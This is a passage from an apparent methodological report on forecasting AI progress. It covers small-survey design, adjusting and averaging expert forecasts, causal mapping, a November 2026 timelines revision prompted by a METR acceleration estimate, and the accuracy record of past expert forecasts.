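Comparing only the people who answered both times removes these jumps but leaves a smaller sample. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. The group's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was probably too small for even a 14-year change to be statistically significant.

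Survey teams also compete for experts' patience. In 2020 the Delphi study's organisers warned that inexperienced teams could exhaust the pool of AI experts. The pool has grown since then, but so has the demand on it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues sent most people on their list an announcement, an invitation and up to four reminders within three weeks, and LEAP has since asked many leading researchers to commit for several years. None of these studies measured how many people declined because they were tired of surveys. A small team should assume that some will, and should use published answers where they already cover its question.

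### The minimum for a small survey

A team with 30 or 40 respondents can't match the sample sizes of these surveys, but it can avoid most of their wording problems. Before inviting anyone, it should write down which population it wants to survey, list the members and draw names at random. It should then try the questions on a few doctoral students and have them explain in their own words what each one means. If the students describe three different quantities, as happened with LEAP's scenarios, the question needs rewriting.

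The survey should ask each expert for her own probability of the event the team cares about. If that forecast can't be scored, a second question can cover something that will be settled within a year or two. For the main target, the team should ask half the sample how likely the event is by given years, ask the other half in which year it reaches given probabilities, and report both results. With 15 or 20 people in each half, the team will notice only a large difference, but the difference in the 2023 survey was a factor of two. A small team can also show each expert the curve that her answers imply and ask whether she believes it, which would be impractical with thousands of people.

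One reminder and a modest payment will probably improve the response rate. If the team repeats the survey, it should keep the wording and order of the questions the same, and report the change among people who answered both times separately from the change in the whole group.

Readers need to see the exact questions, the dates of the survey, how the team chose people, how many it invited and how many answered each question. The team should also disclose any answers it removed, how it combined the rest, and the results before any reweighting. The numbers should add up. Gruetzemacher's paper gives response rates of 37.5% for the two general conferences and 50.6% for the one on human-level AI, but its own counts give about 42% and 37.5%, which reverses the order. All this fits in a short note, such as this invented one:

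> We drew 120 people at random from 600 authors of recent papers on AI agents. We found working addresses for 111 and received 27 answers (24%) between 2 and 16 March. Six respondents (22%) work at AI companies, compared with 31% of the people we drew. Among the 14 people who gave a year for a 50% chance, the median was 2031. Among the 13 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the probability reached 50% in 2034. We did not remove or weight any answers. The full questions are attached.

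## How are the inputs combined into one forecast?

A small team may have a trend line that points to 2028, a survey with a median of 2032 and interview notes that explain only part of the gap. Merging them takes the fewest resources if the team treats the trend as a baseline forecast, shows it to the experts with the other evidence, and lets each expert change it for a stated reason. The team then needs a rule for combining the experts' forecasts into one. More ambitious methods involve mapping the technologies that have to arrive first and calculating a date from the map.

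### Adjusting a baseline forecast

Most of the evidence on adjustment comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Software forecasts demand from past sales, and planners adjust the result when they think they know better. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. The planners had changed 75% of them and were too confident that this would help. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, but small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it. Downward changes helped more often than upward ones.

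*Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) used about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to the computer forecasts typically improved accuracy for only around half of the products. The planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to things that didn't matter.

Other studies show where experts are more useful. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a comparison in which experienced warehouse planners did no better than a statistical method on stable series but did better on highly variable ones. It also describes a British healthcare company whose managers were good at picking out the statistical forecasts that needed changing, though their changes were too optimistic on average. Guidance also seems to help. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*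 (2024) reports two case studies in which forecasters followed a set procedure for estimating the effects of particular events. Their forecasts were more accurate than both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecasts alone.

These results may not carry over fully to AI, partly because an AI forecaster may wait years to learn whether a change helped, while a demand planner finds out soon. The advantage of downward changes is especially doubtful for AI, because it probably reflects companies' hopes for high sales. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of task length and LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath were both too low, so adjusting them downwards would have made them worse.

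OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, recommends changing a forecast only when the expert has important information that the model lacks. This advice is easier to transfer to AI forecasting. For example, "chips will keep getting better" is a poor reason to bring forward a date based on a compute trend. Past improvements in chips are already part of that trend, so an expert who adjusts for them counts them twice.

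Suppose a trend gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some target by the end of 2028. An expert raises this to 55% because two developers have opened much larger data centres than the trend implied. The team should write down both numbers, her reason, her evidence and what would make her reverse the change, such as new models from those data centres that are no better than the trend predicted. According to OTexts, such a record should discourage needless changes. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) similarly limits an AI agent to revising a baseline through a restricted set of actions backed by evidence.

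Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* also recommends having more than one person estimate the size of a change, and breaking the estimate into parts. The team could estimate how much extra compute the data centres provide, then how much that compute would improve the models.

Keeping both numbers lets the team measure *forecast value added*, the gain in accuracy from changing a statistical forecast. If the event happens, the expert's change improves the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.20. If it doesn't, the change worsens the score from 0.16 to 0.30. One result proves little, but a few dozen short-term questions would begin to show whether the adjustments are worth making. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) points out that adjusting forecasts also takes time and money.

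### Three ways to average a panel

Suppose three experts give final forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%. The table shows the combined forecast under three common rules, first with these numbers and then with the highest forecast raised to 99.9%.

| Rule | 10%, 20%, 60% | 10%, 20%, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 43% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 75% |

For the last rule, the team converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 0.11, 0.25 and 1.5. It multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root, and converts the result (0.35) back to a probability.

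*Aggregating predictions from experts* traces the mean to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that an equally weighted average of people's guesses can be accurate. The mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual experts' scores. If the event happens, the three experts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.54, and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The median would score 0.64 and the geometric mean of odds 0.55, both worse than the experts' average. The mean is also the natural choice when the experts hold competing theories, only one of which can be right, and the team considers each equally likely.

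A single typing error or misread question has little effect on the median. The median also works for dates when someone answers "never", which makes a mean impossible to calculate. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If the expert who said 60% is the only one who has seen the newest systems, using the median discards most of what she knows.

If all the experts learn a new fact that carries the same weight for each of them, the geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether they update before or after their forecasts are combined, but the simple average doesn't. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a very similar rule as arguably more reasonable than the simple average. But when Seaver compared the simple average with the geometric mean of odds in 1978, using 11 groups of four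 people and 100 trivia questions, the two did about equally well.

The choice of averaging method matters most for very small or very large probabilities. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have a mean of about 5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1%. If one expert answers 100%, the geometric mean of odds also gives 100%, whatever everyone else said. Some experts gave such answers in Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey, so a team that uses this method should set limits, such as 1% and 99%, before it collects any forecasts.

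All three rules can produce forecasts that are too cautious. Suppose three experts would each say 50% without any evidence, and each then finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Every rule gives 70%, but someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds and reach 93%. Forecasters therefore sometimes push the combined forecast further from a starting point, or *extremize* it. *Combining Probability Forecasts* shows that a small push is more likely to help than to harm when experts have different amounts of information. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that a related correction for forecasts of quantities can beat plain averaging.

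The difficulty in extremizing AI forecasts is choosing the starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The evidence points to more rain than usual, so the forecast should move up, away from 20%. Moving it away from 50% would lower it. If a team takes the 26% from the table and increases its log-odds distance from the starting point by half, the result is 17% with a starting point of 50% and 47% with a base rate of 5%. Nobody knows the base rate for an event such as the first fully automated AI laboratory. Experts who have read the same indicator sheet also share much of their information, which weakens the reason for extremizing.

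A small team should therefore probably leave extremizing out. Before it sees any answers, it can choose whether the median or the mean will be the headline figure, then publish both along with the individual forecasts. When the median and mean are far apart, as 20% and 30% are here, it is worth calling the expert who said 60% to ask why. The team could also give more weight to experts who have been more accurate in the past, but only if it has a record of their earlier forecasts.

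### Judgmental distillation mapping

An average hides what has to happen before the target event. Two experts may both give 2032 for automated AI research, one because she doubts that AI will choose good experiments by then and the other because he expects a shortage of chips. Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping to keep such steps visible. It has four stages:

1. The team collects historical data and statistical forecasts, experts' judgements, and scenarios from interviews, workshops or an earlier round. It breaks this material into pieces that experts can comment on.
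2. The experts say which technologies depend on which others. The team reduces their answers to a *causal map*, in which each point (or node) is a technology and each arrow means that one technology helps bring about another. Gruetzemacher expected a typical map to have between six and 20 nodes.
3. The team forecasts the first technologies on the map directly, using methods such as Delphi, prediction markets or superforecasters. It needs a spread of possible dates for each one, because a single best guess would hide the uncertainty.
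4. A computer calculates dates for the later technologies by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which it repeatedly draws random dates for the first technologies and works out what would follow from them.

The method is more complicated than a survey because Gruetzemacher thought ordinary methods couldn't forecast the later technologies directly. People may be able to judge when AI will complete month-long programming tasks, but find it much harder to judge when a technology will arrive if it depends on this and five other advances.

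In a small invented map, automated AI research needs agents that can work unsupervised for a month and AI that can choose good experiments, and it arrives one year after both exist. Suppose experts think each of the two is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2029, 2030 or 2031. In one run of the simulation, the computer might draw 2028 for the agents and 2031 for choosing experiments, so automated research would arrive in 2032, one year after the later date. The forecast probability of automated research by 2030 is the share of 10,000 runs in which it arrives by then.

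The combined forecast depends heavily on whether the two advances tend to arrive together. Each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. The chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if they are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together. The same forecasts for each technology can therefore produce a 25% or a 50% chance of automated research by 2030.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of prerequisites on the map. With six prerequisites, each with a 50% chance of arriving in time, the probability that all of them do is 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together. AI advances share causes such as more computing power and better training methods, so a team that assumes independence will usually get dates that are too late. When a map contains alternative routes, the dates will usually be too early instead. If either of two advances would be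 enough and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, the probability that at least one does is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they always arrive together.

To estimate the connection, the team can also ask an expert how likely it is that AI can choose good experiments by 2029 if the agents exist by then. If she says 80%, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Her answers also imply only a 20% chance of good experiment choice by 2029 if the agents don't exist by then, and the team should check that she accepts this. A full map takes so much expert time partly because it needs many such questions.

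Whoever reduces the input to a map decides which nodes to merge and which arrows to keep, so two teams with the same interviews could draw different maps and get different dates. The map also focuses on technology. Gruetzemacher left political, social and economic factors to a later stage of scenario planning, but a new law or an electricity shortage could delay several nodes at once.

### What the dissertation demonstrated

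The example map in Gruetzemacher's 2019 article used randomly assigned dates. In his 2020 dissertation, he developed and demonstrated two new mapping techniques, alongside a survey, interviews, an analysis of publication data and a Delphi study. He wrote that he knew of no earlier demonstration of such a combined framework on any subject. Two of the techniques produced forecasts.

The dissertation did not settle whether a map predicts better than asking similar experts when a later technology will arrive. The map would have to predict noticeably better to justify the extra work. Until someone compares the two, a small team has little reason to build a map of 20 nodes, though a map of three or four nodes may help it notice a prerequisite it had forgotten.

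### Early warning signs

A team can also draw a causal map without calculating any dates. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses one to find early warning signs of major advances in AI, which it calls canaries. Experts list milestones on the way to some event, then draw arrows to show which milestones depend on which. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on. For example, if progress on long-term memory would help AI with research, management and household work, memory is a better canary than an advance that helps with only one of these.

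Cremer and Whittlestone suggest asking experts only about what they know firsthand. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the milestones towards human-level AI, but she can say what her current methods fail to do, and the team can turn each failure into a milestone. Psychologists can name human abilities that machines still lack. The team could collect milestones in a few interviews and then use a survey to check which ones a larger group accepts.

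The two methods have much in common, and Cremer and Whittlestone agree with Gruetzemacher that studying how milestones relate to each other could make up for some of the weaknesses of surveys. But they think that for very broad questions, putting numbers on the arrows may add little and give a false sense of certainty. Judgmental distillation mapping needs those numbers to produce a date.

Canaries suit a team that wants to know what to watch and when to reconsider its plans, but they don't show whether a government should budget for 2028 or 2035. They can also fail if AI reaches the final goal by a route that isn't on the map, and Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. A low-effort compromise is to choose two or three canaries, word each as a checkable target, and ask experts for the probability of each by a given date. This way, the team uses the map to choose its questions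 and can score the answers.

### A forecast revised in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines its inputs in a computer simulation and then adjusts the results by hand. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

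By August 2026 the model could estimate the distance to automated coding from three kinds of data: the length of task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster assigned weights to the three methods, and the model used those weights to combine the results. The forecasters then adjusted the combined forecast and wrote down their reasons. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

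In November, METR published the new input, an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

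From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The figure depends slightly on what "80% of the acceleration" means. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while taking 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%.

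The group then changed its forecasts for a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. In November all the forecasters considered it likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

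| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the existing model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

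In the last method, the model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions, and the team discards those in which AI is not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The remaining simulations give the new forecast. This filtering is a quick way to add one new fact to a complicated model. But if fewer than 4% of simulations reach 1.7, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 remain, and the forecast rests on combinations of assumptions that the team recently thought unlikely. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates became later.

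The filter also helps to show what caused the revision. With only the new speed-up added, the old model gave February 2027, earlier than any of the simpler methods. The METR estimate alone was therefore enough to move the forecast into 2027, and the simpler methods made the date somewhat later. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single influence on their views. The simpler methods aren't fully independent of one another, since two of them can use the same staff reports of how much AI helps.

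A great deal therefore depends on one uncertain measurement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark analysis gave a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

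Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They consider their explanations of why the old model was wrong highly preliminary. They also note that staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the forecasts too early, and that most of the simple methods ignore the further acceleration from automation, which would make the forecasts too late.

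Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, if the report is taken at face value, and more moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He argued that many people were only now accepting evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some were now overreacting.

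A small team that gets a surprising new input can try other values to see how much its forecast changes. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4. Running the model at both ends as well as at 1.7 would take little extra time, and the spread of dates would show readers how much the forecast depends on this one number.

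## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

Many forecasts of AI made since 2022 can now be checked. Experts have usually underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Their one-year forecasts have been much more accurate than their longer ones. Experts have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, though not on forecasting questions in general.

### The 2022 tournament

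In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

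By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
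| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the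 air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may come from knowing the subject, or from specialists' tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

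Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On all four AI questions, though, predicting no change would have been wrong. Educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, with a typical score at about the third percentile of the tournament.

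Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in benchmark forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters were again the furthest off. Machine-learning researchers improved over time, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was better calibrated.

### Survey milestones

The published AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, write a song that could pass for a popular musician's, and fine-tune a language model unaided. Agents that can finish a week's programming work can probably already build the website and fine-tune the model. Reaching these milestones two years early would not count against the forecast, since a 50% chance by 2028 includes a sizeable chance by 2026.

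The same survey's forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 respondents put the 50% date for proving theorems worthy of a top journal 22 years away. They put the date for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away, in 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median had moved later, to about 2054.

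AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine covered the result the same day in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

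### Forecasts for one year ahead

Shorter forecasts have a better record. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters of respondents said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

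| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
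| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, but the public worried about technology much less than respondents had expected.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas, and OpenAI raised all three. Respondents had given a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

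Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions, 77% of the 906 ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record of one-year forecasts. It graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether 48% correct is a good result depends on how bold the predictions were, and readers can't judge that because the predictions came without probabilities.

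In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project announced a second survey with AI Digest, again covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The survey's forecasts run to the end of December 2026, so nobody can fully score them yet.

### Todd's comparison

Todd, a writer who also forecasts for LEAP, reviewed 18 months of predictions in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts were closer but still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The figures he discusses include these:

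| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP's experts (median) | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd, well above LEAP's average | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, as measured by METR | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
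| Work assisted by AI | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

LEAP's FrontierMath question covered the benchmark's three easier tiers, and the organisers told the experts that the best model had solved 19% of the problems in those tiers. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030. The public's median forecast was 50%. Nearly everyone's forecast was too low, and the public was further off than the experts.

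Todd's ranking of company leaders has weaker support. LEAP asked its experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, but Todd judged the leaders mostly by their public statements, and leaders can choose what to predict and how vaguely. His rule of thumb is that something a leader promised in six months would arrive in six to 18 months. That works as a rough correction, but it can't be used to calculate a Brier score comparable with the panel's.

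Not every forecast was too slow. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### A 60% chance that came true early

Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). AI then solved two within 15 months.

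This doesn't show that 60% was a bad forecast. An expert who says 60% thinks the event is more likely than not, and if it happens, her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 she would get for saying 50%. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so we can learn almost nothing about it from one outcome.

The early date is stronger evidence against the panel, because the 10% forecast for 2027 covers it. Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that the panel's 10% was right and that the true chance was 40%. After the event, she should put the chance that the panel's forecast was too low at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. She should trust the panel less, but there is still a 20% chance that its forecast was right.

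The official outcome may also differ from what happened in mathematics. LEAP will count a solution only if the Clay Institute reports one, and a panel of five mathematicians may have to judge how much AI contributed. Several experts gave low forecasts because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so some of them may have been right about its procedures even if they look badly wrong about AI. If the institute confirms nothing until late 2028, the answer for 2027 will be "no". The median forecasts for the three dates would then have an average Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.54 if the answer is "yes" for all three.

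The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. Many of those with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company would solve one of the seven problems in 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a different company solved it after 20 months. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

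### Knowledge, data, skill or luck

Subject knowledge probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. The experts beat the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament and beat the public in LEAP. But some of the people who knew the most mathematics were among the most doubtful about the Millennium problems, because they knew how much new thinking the problems required. One expert in the field wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative mathematics. Knowing why a problem is hard for people may not help much in predicting when AI will solve it.

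General forecasting skill has helped less in forecasting AI than superforecasters' earlier records would suggest. A likely explanation is that habits that work well in geopolitics, such as expecting little change, work badly for a technology that improves quickly. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of LEAP's first surveys, compared with 44 minutes for experts.

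Using recent data seems to matter more. Todd attributes many of his errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, so he underrated a jump from 2% to 4%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

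Chance could account for many of the smaller differences. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but a gap that size could easily be luck (*p* = 0.39). Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics, but Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did in July 2025. Thousands of people make public predictions about AI, so somebody was likely to get this right, and this one success is weak evidence of Schmidt's skill.

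### Reasons to discount the record

People who review old forecasts can choose the ones that make their point. This is a concern with Todd's comparison, because he chose the examples after he knew many of the results. It is less of a problem for the 2022 tournament, where the organisers wrote the questions beforehand and assessed all 38 that had resolved. But they still had to choose which benchmarks to ask about, and forecasters tend to choose well-known ones. AI companies work hard to raise their scores on these, so progress on them may be faster than on tasks nobody measures.

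Forecasts that were too low can also be proven wrong sooner than those that were too high. We already know that 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 was too low, because a score has passed it. If the forecast had been 100% on a much harder test by the same date, nobody could show that it was too high until 2031. The long-range forecasts that people can judge in 2026 are therefore mostly those that underestimated AI. One-year forecasts avoid this problem because they all come due together, and their errors were more balanced.

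Another difficulty is that the questions aren't independent. The same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and probably helped with the Olympiad too. If the four outcomes in the tournament were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and what happened would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If one common cause decided all four, they would count as a single question, and the ratio would be only between two and four. The true ratio is somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one. LEAP's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro also share causes.

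### From 18 months to decades

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The tournament therefore gives little support for using short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The next large set of results is due in 2030, but some of them will barely help show which group forecast better. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but if he doesn't, it will have been only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast, which is very weak evidence that theirs was better.

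Long-term forecasts also depend on things that hardly affect short-term forecasts, such as laws, wars, energy supply and whether today's methods keep working. An expert who correctly extends a benchmark trend for a year hasn't shown that she can predict when the trend will end.

### Evidence about the inputs

AI Digest's survey offers a rough test of how much a new benchmark score improves forecasts. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The new score brought forecasts much closer to the result, though different people answered before and after it. The 25% came from OpenAI's own tests and was higher than Epoch AI's best score for o3, which was nearer 19%.

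Better baselines would not have removed all of the error. The survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, well short of $30.4 billion. On Cybench, the respondents who explained their forecasts often hadn't extended the past trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking.

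Current indicators and simple trends are therefore the best-supported inputs on Gruetzemacher's list. Surveys have done reasonably well over one year and badly over longer periods. Interviews and technology mining still have no comparable record. DeepMind's statement about Navier–Stokes is the kind of clue an interview might produce, but one useful clue can't show that interviews improve forecasts. A team could begin to test whether they do by asking its experts several dozen short-term questions and giving a random half of the experts the interview notes before they answer.

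## How many experts are enough?

About ten experts are enough for most forecasts of AI, provided they don't all rely on the same information. A hundred would be only slightly more accurate, because experts share many of their errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Describing what a whole profession thinks takes a much larger sample.

### The error of an average

Suppose *n* experts forecast the same quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach some target. Their *bias*, *b*, is their average error over many such questions. The *variance*, *s*², measures how widely each expert's errors scatter around that bias. The *correlation*, *r*, measures how closely two experts' errors move together from one question to the next. If *r* is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same error.

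To find the variance of the panel's average, we add up the variances of all the experts and the covariances of all the pairs, then divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², counting each pair in both orders:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

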